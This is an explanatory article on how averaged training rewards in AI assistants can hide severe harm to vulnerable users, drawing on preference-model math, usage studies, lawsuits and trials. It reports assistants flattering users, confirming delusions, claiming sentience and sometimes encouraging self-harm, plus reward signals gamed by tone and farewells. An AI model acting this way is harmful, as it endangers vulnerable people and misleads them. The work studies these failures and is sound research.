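# Average wellbeing gains and severe harm to vulnerable users in trained AI assistants

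## How assistants learn from feedback and what a wellbeing reward is

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI are large language models that developers train partly on people's reactions to what they write. Most of that training favours replies that people like, but some researchers want developers to favour replies that do people good, using a score for the user's wellbeing as the training signal. Either approach raises an average score over a very large number of conversations, and that average can rise while a few users come to serious harm.

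Suppose a developer adjusts its assistant to sound warmer and disagree less. Most users barely notice and rate the replies slightly higher. One user has hardly slept for a week and believes he has found a secret code in radio broadcasts. The new version calls the code remarkable and offers to help him extend it, whereas the old one suggested that he rest and talk to someone he trusts. He is delighted and his rating goes up too, so every figure the developer checks has improved. His case is an example of tail harm, which is severe harm that occurs in a small share of conversations or users. OpenAI had a comparable failure in April 2025 with a ChatGPT update that test users had liked. It withdrew the update within days and reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had validated doubts and fuelled anger.

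### From raw text to a preference model

Training begins with pretraining, in which a neural network is trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. This training adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The resulting base model can continue almost any text, but it has no particular tendency to answer a question rather than follow it with more questions. The later steps that turn it into an assistant are called post-training.

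Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the training procedure that was standard when ChatGPT appeared. First, the developer fine-tunes the base model on roughly 10,000 example exchanges to teach it the question-and-answer format. Then people compare pairs of replies to the same prompt, and the developer trains a second model, called the preference model or reward model, to predict their choices. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI used 33,000 prompts at this stage. Finally, the assistant writes replies to another set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), the preference model scores them, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. This last stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), though people often use the name for the whole procedure. Training procedures in 2026 have many more rounds and add other rewards,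 such as automatic checks on mathematical answers.

The preference model gives each reply a single number. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a textbook overview, sets out the usual assumption linking these numbers to people's choices, the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

Here *x* is the prompt and the conversation so far, *y*₁ and *y*₂ are two replies, and *r* is the score. Replies with equal scores each win half the time. A reply that leads by one point wins 73% of comparisons, and one that leads by two points wins 88%. The developer fits *r* to make the choices people made as probable as possible, which means maximizing the average of log *P* over all *N* comparisons.

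So averaging begins before the assistant has learned anything. Each of the *N* comparisons has weight 1/*N*, whether the rater was choosing between two soup recipes or between two answers to a person who has stopped taking their medication. A comparison also records only which reply the rater preferred, not how much was at stake.

The scores have no common zero, either. The formula contains only differences between the scores of replies to the same prompt, so adding ten points to every reply to one prompt would leave the fit unchanged. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta's preference model gave systematically lower scores to longer conversations, and when the team used low average scores to select difficult prompts, they ended up with four times too many role-play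 and romantic ones. An average of such scores across users would therefore be a poor measure of their wellbeing even if the raters had been judging wellbeing. Meta's model also predicted annotators' choices only roughly, matching them 75% of the time on finished conversations and 65% on live chats, compared with 50% for guessing.

### What RLHF maximizes

*Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) gives the standard objective in a form that makes the averaging visible:

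$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\, r(x,y)\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The assistant in training is π, which assigns a probability to every possible reply. The inner expectation is the average score of its replies to one prompt. The outer expectation averages over prompts from a distribution *D*. The KL term (for Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the assistant's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, π_ref, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. Developers include this penalty because the preference model is an imperfect measure of what people want, and maximizing its score without a penalty tends to produce replies that score well for bad reasons.

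*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the best possible solution, in which each reply's original probability is multiplied by *e* to the power of *r*/β and the results are rescaled to add up to one. If β is 1, a one-point advantage in score multiplies a reply's odds over a rival by about 2.7. If β is 0.1, the factor is about 22,000. A small β can therefore make the assistant almost certain to give a reply that raters only slightly prefer.

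That solution treats every prompt separately, so how often a prompt appears in *D* doesn't affect it. If training reached this ideal, the outer average would be harmless, and errors in *r* would be the only problem. Real training falls short because one set of weights produces all the replies and training stops after a limited number of steps. A habit of warmth that earns high reward in thousands of ordinary chats can therefore carry over to the rare chat in which it is dangerous. Two people in very different states may also type the same words, and even the ideal solution would then draw both replies from the same set of probabilities.

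The expected reward is also an average over the conversations the developer sampled, which may not represent the full range of users. Nie and colleagues filter their traffic for privacy and safety, remove prompts that closely resemble others, reserve at least 10% of the sample for opening turns, and allow no single character more than 3% of conversations. These choices are reasonable for a product, but each one changes whose conversations the average covers. Lambert points out that in the usual setup, a complete episode is one prompt and one reply, and the reply doesn't affect which prompt comes next. The average therefore excludes anything the user does afterward.

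### Training on thumbs and hearts

Developers can also use people's reactions to the assistant's replies, such as a thumbs-up, thumbs-down or emoji. OpenAI says that whether users like a reply is one of several considerations in choosing reward signals, along with correctness, helpfulness and safety, and that the relative weights of the signals shape the resulting model.

Meta's *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a detailed trial of this, using the heart that users of the Meta AI chatbot can put on a reply. About one message in a thousand gets a heart. The team trained a model to estimate the probability that a reply would get one, using a million examples in which the share with hearts was raised to 10%. They then added this estimate as a third reward beside helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (weight 0.3), once at a weight of 0.1 and once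 at 0.3, and compared both versions with a baseline on live users.

Hearts rose by 9.7% at the lower weight and by 28% at the higher one, the latter from about 1,000 per million replies to about 1,280. The training therefore changed replies for all users based on a reaction that almost nobody gives. The most visible change was a bubblier tone, and the largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The helpfulness score fell by 4% at the lower weight and 16% at the higher one. Because people often leave a heart when they say goodbye, the most heavily trained version said "bye" in 2.8% of its replies, against 0.7% for the baseline, sometimes to users who had shown no sign of leaving. The heart model also tended to give justified refusals lower scores. Filtering its training data hardly helped, so the team relied on the safety reward to limit this.

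Nie and colleagues tried similar signals and decided against using them directly in reinforcement learning. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, so a model trained to predict thumbs-ups learned to reward sycophancy (agreement or praise that the facts do not justify). It also scored long answers higher than clarifying questions. In one failed version of the assistant, the reward model's scores rose sharply while real users' engagement fell. The team still used predicted thumbs-ups in a more limited way, to help rank candidate replies. The best replies then serve as training examples.

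All these signals measure approval. An annotator reading the radio-code conversation might well prefer the reply that suggests rest, while the man gives a thumbs-up to the other reply.

### What could stand for wellbeing

A wellbeing reward is a training score that stands for how much a conversation benefits the user, whatever signal the developer computes it from. In the objective above it takes the place of *r*, or joins a weighted sum with other rewards. The possible signals differ a good deal in cost:

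- Users can rate how much a conversation helped them, which is cheap but captures only their opinion at that moment.
- Follow-up surveys can ask people how they are doing hours, days or weeks later; in *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of chatbot advice on relationships, participants answered outcome questions after each of five daily conversations.
- Clinicians or other experts can read conversations and judge them, though only for a small sample.
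- Another language model can check each reply for features that psychologists associate with wellbeing, and Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, suggest looking at whether the reply invites the user to take another person's perspective and keeps emotional support separate from endorsement.
- A model can learn to predict how a conversation will eventually turn out from its first part, which supplies a score long before the real outcome arrives.

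Anderson and colleagues propose that each company running an assistant offer at least one widely accessible, opt-in mode trained and evaluated for long-term wellbeing. They define wellbeing as how far an interaction supports a person's functioning and life outcomes over a longer period, rather than the person's mood during it. The ordinary mode would stay as it is for coding, summaries and similar work.

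They object to the present approach mostly because it misses long-term effects. A rater who compares two replies doesn't see how either affects the user over the following weeks. The developer seldom learns about outcomes such as regret or progress towards a goal, and even then it is hard to tell which of several hundred replies was responsible. Training therefore relies on approval, which is plentiful. They propose letting users choose a role for the assistant (a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator, or a coach that challenges them). The assistant would have to give a short reason whenever it pushed back, and users could always overrule it.

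Anderson and colleagues answer the objection that long-term measurement is noisy and intrusive by arguing that developers already optimize for engagement and retention, which can also shape people's lives and which nobody audits. That is a fair point about current practice, but it does not establish that a survey three weeks later is accurate enough to train on. They seem to accept this, since they would use follow-ups for evaluation first and for training only where someone has validated them. They answer the charge of paternalism by appealing to choice and reversibility, while granting that defaults and labels can still steer people. They also reject the view that a better interface would be enough, because a model that has learned to seek approval would keep working against it. OpenAI announced a step in a similar direction in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, saying it would revise its use of feedback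 to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction, though satisfaction is still not the same as benefit.

Averaging across users raises the same question for a wellbeing mode as it does for thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Anderson and colleagues want developers to compare results across groups and set explicit bounds on failures such as unjustified agreement and encouragement to escalate, which would partly address it. But their suggestions for training objectives include no rule for combining the wellbeing of different users. Without one, a developer would probably use the ordinary average, in which small benefits to many people can outweigh a disaster for one. Users' right to overrule the assistant also creates a difficulty, since the person most convinced of a delusion is plausibly also the most likely to switch the wellbeing mode off.

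### Replies, conversations and people

"Average wellbeing" can mean an average over replies, conversations or people, and the results can differ widely. Suppose that in one month Ana has one conversation of five replies, while Ben has five conversations of twenty replies each. Ben gets 95% of the weight in an average over replies, 83% in an average over conversations, and half in an average over people.

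Apart from how to count, the developer has to decide what each score covers, because some harms are invisible in any single reply. Anderson and colleagues describe a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. Each comforting answer is defensible, but over several weeks the answers put off an honest look at the situation. *Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a general feature of emotional harm from AI systems, which can build up over many turns or months without any one output that a reviewer could flag as wrong. A developer who scored each reply by itself would miss this harm even if they gave Ana and Ben equal weight.

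Most published work measures individual replies, and the RLHF objective scores one reply at a time. Han and colleagues assigned users at random to the three versions of their chatbot but computed the share of prompts that earned a heart, so a person who sent a hundred prompts counted a hundred times. They also treated every prompt as an independent trial. This probably makes the 9.7% result look more certain than it is, and its confidence interval only just excludes zero. Wellbeing, as Anderson and colleagues use the term, describes a person over weeks or months. To train on it, a developer would need to link conversations to the people who had them and score what happened to those people. The standard objective includes neither step.

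## Which users are vulnerable and how often severe harm occurs

The harm an average can hide depends on which users are at risk and how many there are. A user is vulnerable to a given reply if a lasting trait or a passing state makes it more likely to harm them than other people. For example, an assistant's enthusiasm about a business idea does most people no harm, but it could ruin someone in a manic episode who is about to put their savings into the idea.

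The evidence covers five main kinds of vulnerability, which often overlap:

- A person in acute crisis, such as someone considering suicide or living with a violent partner, may act on a bad reply before anyone can correct it.
- A person with delusions holds fixed beliefs that contrary evidence does not change, and a person in a manic state has abnormally high energy and confidence. Either may take agreement as proof.
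- An isolated person has few others who might contradict the assistant.
- A dependent user has come to need the assistant in order to cope. Long hours alone don't establish this, since a programmer may use an assistant all day and never miss it at the weekend.
- A minor has less experience with which to judge advice, and the assistant may not know the user's age.

Being a minor lasts for years and ends on a known date. A history of psychotic illness is a lasting trait, even if the person is well most of the time. Crises and episodes of delusion or mania are temporary, and isolation and dependence can begin or end as someone's life changes. There is little data on how long such periods last. Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed accounts of mental harm that people linked to chatbots in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*. In the 84 accounts that gave a duration,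 the median was four months, and the middle half ranged from six weeks to nine months. An acute crisis may pass much sooner. Even a complete list of vulnerable users would therefore be badly out of date within a year.

### Severe vulnerability in Claude conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from between 12 and 19 December 2025. To protect privacy, they had language models read them. A small model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on several scales.

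On the vulnerability scale, "mild" means ordinary stress that the person is coping with. "Moderate" means acute distress, major disruption or impaired decision-making, and "severe" means the person's ability to cope is badly compromised, as in an acute crisis or immediate danger. Emotional attachment and reliance have separate scales, where "severe" describes someone who cannot get through the day without the assistant.

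About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability, and about 31,000 conversations, or 2%, showed moderate or severe vulnerability. Summaries of the severe conversations describe people with several problems at once, including abuse, illness, debt and thoughts of suicide. Most people in the moderate and severe group had some support from family or professionals, but that support had gaps.

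The team also rated each conversation's "reality distortion potential", meaning its potential to leave the user with false beliefs. It was severe in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. A conversation gets this rating if the assistant confirms a delusional belief or supplies fabricated information, so not every case involves a delusion. In one group of severe cases, Claude treated coincidences and technical glitches as proof of organised stalking, over 30 to 50 exchanges or more. In another, it assured users that they were prophets or divine beings. Across moderate and severe cases, Claude was usually agreeing with a belief the user had brought to the conversation, and the distortion usually grew over time. Users gave conversations with distortion potential a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

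Ratings of potential cover only what was said in a conversation, so Sharma and colleagues looked separately for signs that users had adopted a false belief. They found such signs in 0.048% of conversations, some of which had only moderate potential. Some of these users had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators, and most still held the belief. The researchers regard 0.048% as a lower bound because people seldom return to a chat to report what happened later.

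The rates were much higher in personal conversations. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, as did about 5% of those on health and on society and culture, compared with less than 1% in software development. These percentages are not comparable with the 0.076%, because they include moderate cases and two further kinds of potential, in which users hand over their moral judgments or their decisions to the assistant. But they show how much the overall rate depends on what people use Claude for. Software accounted for about 40% of conversations, and if that share grew, the overall rate would fall even if no users were safer.

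The ratings are also rough. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a generous test on a four-level scale because it counts "moderate" and "severe" as agreement. When the true rate is below one in a thousand, a few such errors can change the estimate substantially. The first filter also removed about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept. Distortion potential rose with the user's vulnerability, as expected, but the same model judged both from the same transcript, so one judgment may have influenced the other. The rates may not apply to other assistants, which have different users and behave differently.

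It is unclear whether the problem is growing. In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, distortion potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether this reflected changes in Claude's behaviour, in who leaves ratings, or in how willing those users are to confide.

### OpenAI's weekly estimates

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates for ChatGPT by user as well as by message:

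| Possible sign | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The suicide figure for users covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. Some users appear in more than one row, so the rows cannot be added up. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at about that time, so 0.07% would be about 560,000 people a week and 0.15% about 1.2 million.

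OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can greatly change such figures. Suppose that one user in 10,000 shows signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that flags this user and wrongly flags six others would produce a figure of exactly 0.07%, seven times the true rate. The true rate could also be higher than the measured one, because detectors miss people who express themselves vaguely.

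The company expected to revise these estimates but does not seem to have published new ones. Its first report on teenagers came out in October 2026. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) mainly cites the report's figures on time spent. Teenagers spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, but that average doesn't show that a small group, fewer than 2%, use it for more than three hours at a stretch.

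### Converting between conversations, weeks and years

Anthropic's figure of one in 300, about 0.33%, is more than twice OpenAI's 0.15% for suicidal planning, but this does not show that Claude's users are in a worse state. A Claude conversation can count as severe because of debt or domestic violence, while OpenAI's figure covers only suicide. Anthropic's figure is also a share of conversations, whereas OpenAI's is a share of weekly active users.

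Converting one into the other takes two more numbers. Let *p* be the share of conversations that show severe vulnerability, *n* the average number of conversations per user per week, and *k* the average number of severe conversations among users who have at least one that week. The share of weekly users affected is then

$$u = \frac{p\,n}{k}$$

Sharma and colleagues looked at each conversation in isolation, so their analysis cannot provide *k*. Suppose, for illustration, that *n* is 10. If every affected user has one severe conversation a week, *u* is 3.3%. If they each have ten conversations a week, all severe, *u* is 0.33%. If they are heavy users with 40 severe conversations each, *u* is 0.08%. The same rate of severe conversations is therefore compatible with weekly rates of affected users that differ by a factor of 40.

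The share of users affected over a year depends on the weekly share and how long each person stays affected. OpenAI's weekly figure for signs of psychosis or mania is 0.07% of users. The yearly share is also 0.07% if the same people show signs every week, but 52 times as high, or 3.6%, if they are different people each week. If each episode instead lasts 17 weeks, roughly the four-month median in Morrin and colleagues' accounts, and the weekly rate is steady, one-seventeenth of the 0.07% are new cases each week. An episode falls at least partly within the year if it begins in one of the year's 52 weeks or the 16 weeks before, so the yearly share includes 68 weeks of new cases. It is therefore 68/17, or four, times the weekly share, which is about 0.28%. This assumes that the set of users stays the same, that nobody has two episodes, that everyone affected uses ChatGPT and shows signs every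 week, and that there are no false alarms. It also treats the median from a self-selected sample as the average length of an episode.

OpenAI's figures count people who show signs of distress or attachment, many of whom may get a good reply, and Anthropic's 0.076% counts replies that could do damage. None of these percentages measures how often severe harm occurs, and the number of people severely harmed by an assistant in a given year remains unknown.

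### People who report harm

Two other studies began with people who said a chatbot had harmed them. The Stanford-led *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined the logs of 19 such users, which contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o, the model whose April 2025 update OpenAI withdrew. The researchers developed 28 codes to classify what users and chatbots wrote, had a language model apply them to every message, and compared its coding with their own on a sample of 560 messages. Agreement was moderate overall and poor for some codes.

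The chatbots attributed great importance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages, and claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2%. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages. Long stretches of conversation also tended to follow messages of this sort. In 69 messages, users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. One of the 19 users died by suicide. The chatbots also encouraged some users who spoke of violence towards others, though Moore and colleagues put the share at a third in one place and 17% in another.

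All 19 logs contain delusions because the researchers left out logs without any. The researchers also had no comparison group of unharmed users, which makes some of the percentages hard to interpret. For example, Moore and colleagues count more than 70% of the chatbots' messages as sycophantic, but their category includes summarizing what the user has just written, which chatbots may do just as often in harmless conversations.

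Morrin and colleagues had more people but much less detail about each. They used 185 reports that the Human Line Project, a support group for people affected by chatbots, collected through an online form between August 2025 and February 2026. The affected people wrote 95 of the reports, and relatives, partners, friends and others wrote the other 90. The median age was 35, and 13 of those affected were under 18. Clinicians found descriptions of delusions in 102 reports, and in 50 of these the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. Nearly half of the 102 involved a belief that the AI was conscious. Of all 185 reports, 57% mentioned isolation, 33% the breakdown of a relationship and 17% the loss of a job. Four described a death by suicide.

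The figure of 50 in 102 is inexact because it comes from short accounts written from memory, which may omit validation that did occur. The raters also agreed only moderately on whether a report described delusions at all (Cohen's kappa was 0.52, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The share of accounts describing a loss of insight was 38 percentage points higher among those written by relatives and others than among first-hand ones. A person who still believes the delusion has no reason to fill in a form about it, so first-hand reports probably leave out many serious cases.

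Samples like these can show that a kind of harm occurs and what it looks like in individual cases, but not how often it occurs, because nobody knows how many similar users had nothing to report or whether chatbot users fall ill more often than other people. The two studies may not be independent, since Moore and colleagues also received logs through the Human Line Project and the same person could appear in both.

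### Whether chatbots cause delusions

Chatbots might cause delusions in people who would otherwise have stayed well, or amplify beliefs that were already forming. People who are falling ill anyway might also just happen to be using chatbots.

The evidence for the first possibility comes mostly from people with no known history of illness. Morrin and colleagues' raters suspected a first episode of mental illness in 44.9% of the reports and a worsening of an existing illness in only 11.4%. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health*, also mentions anecdotal evidence of delusions in people who had been well, but stresses how little anyone outside the companies can find out. One user in Moore and colleagues' study began by writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe it was a sentient version of a character.

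This evidence is weak, however. Agreement between raters on first episodes was only 0.35, and nobody verified the diagnoses. An earlier psychiatric diagnosis appears in 55% of the first-hand reports but only 9% of the others, probably because many relatives and friends did not know of one or did not mention it. Also, among hundreds of millions of users, many will have a first psychotic episode while using ChatGPT regularly, regardless of what it says to them.

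OpenAI similarly says that mental health symptoms exist in all societies and that a growing user base will include people who have them. The content of a delusion doesn't show what caused it, either. Moore and colleagues cite a 1919 work on patients who believed that an "influencing machine" was acting on them, so delusions incorporated new technology long before chatbots existed. Heavy use is also ambiguous, because mania may be what leads someone to chat all night.

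Amplification has better support. In the Claude conversations, users typically sought confirmation, received it and built on it, and the chat logs contain similar exchanges. Moore and colleagues connect this with a psychological account of psychosis in which an exaggerated idea is more likely to become a delusion if other people validate it and never test it against reality. The timing also fits, since in most of the 86 reports that gave a date, the harm began between April and September 2025, just after the sycophantic ChatGPT update and the introduction of memory across chats. But Morrin and colleagues point out that growing use could produce the same pattern. We also can't tell from a transcript how the person would have fared with a different reply. Following similar people over time while they used assistants that behaved differently would provide better evidence, but this is hard to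 do without putting someone at risk.

Chatbots seem likely to make some delusions worse, but it is unproven that they can cause one in a healthy person. This distinction matters less for training than for psychiatry or the law, because training an assistant to agree more does harm if agreement deepens delusions that users already have.

### Two lawsuits

Families have taken the dispute over causation to court, where their claims remain unproven. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son Adam. PolitiFact's *Chatbots’ ‘friend’-like qualities draw scrutiny* reports that he began using ChatGPT regularly for homework in September 2024 and later confided in it, once calling it his only friend. Court records show that ChatGPT told Adam his brother knew only the side of him that Adam let him see, whereas it had seen everything and was still his friend.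 The family alleges that ChatGPT acted as a "suicide coach". OpenAI denies responsibility, saying that Adam had shown risk factors long before he used ChatGPT and that he had broken its terms of use. Earlier risk factors would not settle whether ChatGPT contributed to his death, because a bad reply is most likely to harm someone already at risk.

The other case concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. His estate alleges that ChatGPT confirmed his belief that his mother was spying on him and convinced him that she was trying to kill him, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Her estate has sued separately in a California state court. OpenAI asked a federal judge to dismiss the suit by Soelberg's estate because it overlaps with hers, but the judge refused on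 13 April 2026. Both suits can continue, and the ruling does not decide whether ChatGPT contributed to the deaths.

The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists the Raine case among the 12 coordinated in San Francisco Superior Court, and the suit by Adams's estate later joined the same proceeding. The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) described the main legal questions as still open in May, including whether a chatbot counts as a product and whether the First Amendment protects its output. In early November 2026, Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* still listed both families' claims among the lawsuits facing OpenAI. Other suits had been filed by then. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three on 16 October, and The News International's *OpenAI sued by eight states over ChatGPT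 youth safety* reports that eight US states have sued the company, alleging among other things that ChatGPT reinforces delusions.

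## How an average gain can conceal severe harm

Even a developer who could measure every user's wellbeing exactly might choose a harmful assistant by comparing averages. Suppose one assistant raises the wellbeing of 99.9% of its users by 0.2 points and lowers that of the other 0.1% by 5 points. The mean change is

$$0.999 \times 0.2 - 0.001 \times 5 \approx +0.195$$

Another assistant gives every user 0.19 points and harms nobody. Its mean is lower, so training that maximizes the mean will favour the harmful assistant. For every million users, that choice leaves 1,000 people much worse off and gives each of the others an extra 0.01 points.

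In the mean, the loss counts only in proportion to the share of users who suffer it. In this example, the loss would have to be nearly twice as large, at 9.8 points, before the harmless assistant had the higher mean. If the harm affected one user in 10,000, the loss would have to be about 100 points.

Dilution also makes the harm hard to notice in testing. The losses lower the mean by only about 0.005 points compared with a version that raises everyone's score by 0.2. If users' scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, a test would need about 580,000 users on each version for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. A company with hundreds of millions of users could run such a test with thumbs-up ratings, but could hardly run one with wellbeing surveys. Even if the test detected a drop of 0.005, it would look negligible.

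### Scales with a bottom

The example assumes a scale that can register a five-point loss, but a thumbs-down counts the same however serious the harm. Suppose one assistant annoys three users in 1,000 with a typo, while another makes no typos but gives one user in 1,000 dangerous medical advice. If all of these users press thumbs-down and everyone else presses thumbs-up, the dangerous assistant gets the higher approval rate, 99.9% to 99.7%.

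Questionnaires have finer gradations, but their scales also have end points. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, measured loneliness on a scale from 1 to 4. If one user in 1,000 went from 1 to 4, the largest possible change, the mean would rise by 0.003. Someone who starts at 4 cannot get a worse score, so the scale is least able to detect harm to people who are already badly off. Someone who dies or goes into hospital will probably stop answering, and if the analysis includes only people who finished, the average may even improve.

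A developer could use a wider scale, but they would then have to decide how many points to deduct for a suicide attempt, and averaging would still dilute that deduction.

### How many conversations it takes to rule out harm

Testers often look for severe harm in a sample of conversations and find none. If harm occurs at rate *p* and the conversations are independent, the chance of finding none in *n* conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or roughly *e*^(−*pn*). The testers can rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate that would make this chance less than 5%. Setting *e*^(−*pn*) equal to 0.05 gives *pn* = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3, so the highest rate they cannot rule out is

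$$p_{\max} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Finding no severe harm in 300 conversations is compatible with an underlying rate of 1%, and ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 conversations without severe harm. If an assistant has ten million conversations a day, even a rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean 1,000 severely harmful ones.

The rule also assumes that the sample resembles real use and that the testers recognise every harm. If they recognise only half, the bound doubles to 6/*n*. Thirty thousand conversations with 500 people provide much less evidence about how often people come to harm than the same number with 30,000 people. Reading transcripts one at a time would miss the gradual harms that Anderson and colleagues describe.

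It is even harder to show that an assistant causes a harm that also happens without it. Suppose one person in 1,000 would have a mental health crisis during a study anyway, and the assistant raises that to two. The researchers would need about 23,500 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

### What a randomized trial cannot show

In a randomized trial, researchers assign people by chance to use the assistant or do without it. The two groups are then alike apart from chance differences, so comparing their results estimates the average effect. But no participant can be observed both with and without the assistant, so the trial cannot show what share of people the assistant harmed. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, calls this share the "fraction negatively affected" and works out how far data can narrow it down.

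Suppose 60% of people do well with the assistant and 50% do well without it. Either of these populations would produce that result:

| How a person does | Nobody harmed | As many harmed as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Well either way | 50% | 10% |
| Well only with the assistant (helped) | 10% | 50% |
| Well only without it (harmed) | 0% | 40% |
| Badly either way | 40% | 0% |

In general, if a share *P*₁ does well with the assistant and *P*₀ without it, the share harmed, *H*, satisfies

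$$\max(0,\,P_0-P_1)\;\le\; H\;\le\;\min(P_0,\,1-P_1)$$

The true figure is probably far below 40% in most cases like this one, but the data do not rule out 40%. A bigger trial would measure *P*₀ and *P*₁ more precisely but would not narrow the range of 0% to 40%.

Information about the participants does help. Suppose half of them are isolated, and 30% of this group do well with the assistant, compared with 50% without it. Among the others, 90% do well with it and 50% without it. The overall figures are still 60% and 50%, but the assistant must have harmed at least 20% of the isolated group, which is 10% of all participants. Applying the formula to each half and averaging the results puts the share of all participants harmed between 10% and 30%.

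Kallus did this with data from a French trial of help for unemployed people. Replacing privately run job counselling with a public service slightly raised the share of people who found work within six months. Without information on participants' characteristics, the data were compatible with nobody being worse off. Once Kallus included those characteristics, the lower limit on the share of people harmed rose above zero, so the public service must have left some people unemployed who would have found a job under the private one. The method cannot identify these people, and its results apply only to populations like the one in the trial.

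The problem is much smaller for rare catastrophes. If two people in 10,000 attempt suicide with the assistant and one in 10,000 does without it, the share harmed is between one and two in 10,000 by the formula. The difficulty is recruiting enough participants to measure such low rates. For common harms, such as worsening depression, a trial can easily be large enough to measure the rates with and without the assistant, but the range for the share harmed can still be wide.

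### Trials of chatbots and wellbeing

Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of three modes (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and one of three topic conditions (personal, impersonal or free choice). On average, people became slightly less lonely but also began socializing slightly less. Every group used ChatGPT, so the holidays or the season could explain both changes. With daily use held constant, people in the voice groups ended up a little less lonely than those using text, while people assigned personal topics ended up a little lonelier than those with a free choice.

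The trial could not have detected rare, severe harm. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a companion report, lists the trial's preregistered questions, which cover only differences in the groups' levels of loneliness, socialization, dependence and problematic use. Each group had about 109 people. Participants used ChatGPT for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, and even the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes, so the trial hardly covered the very long conversations that people with delusions have reported.

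In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) did look for harm to individuals. In their trial for the UK AI Security Institute, 2,302 UK adults each talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Eight groups, which differed in the instructions given to the model, discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and a ninth discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of people in the advice groups said they had followed the advice, and the share stayed above 60% even for the most serious problems. Wellbeing was slightly lower in the advice groups than in the hobby group straight after the conversation, but there was no clear difference at the follow-up.

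The researchers then counted the people whose depression or anxiety scores had risen into the clinical range or become markedly worse. About 6–8% of each group had deteriorated in this way, with no sign that advice made a difference. But only about 240 people in the hobby group completed the follow-up, so the trial could reliably have detected only a large effect, roughly an increase from 7% to 12%. Even if the rate was 7% both with and without advice, Kallus's formula implies that advice could have caused up to 7% of people to deteriorate while protecting an equal number of others.

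Luettgau and colleagues also removed the most obvious source of rare, severe harm by having a second model check every reply before the participant saw it. GPT-4o had to replace any reply that the second model flagged. The researchers reviewed the flagged replies by hand and judged some of them, amounting to 0.09% of all replies, potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 participants, or about 1%, would have received at least one of these. Telling GPT-4o to put safety first made no clear difference to how often it wrote them. The filter was a sensible precaution in a study with real people, but it means the researchers measured the effects of GPT-4o with its worst replies removed.

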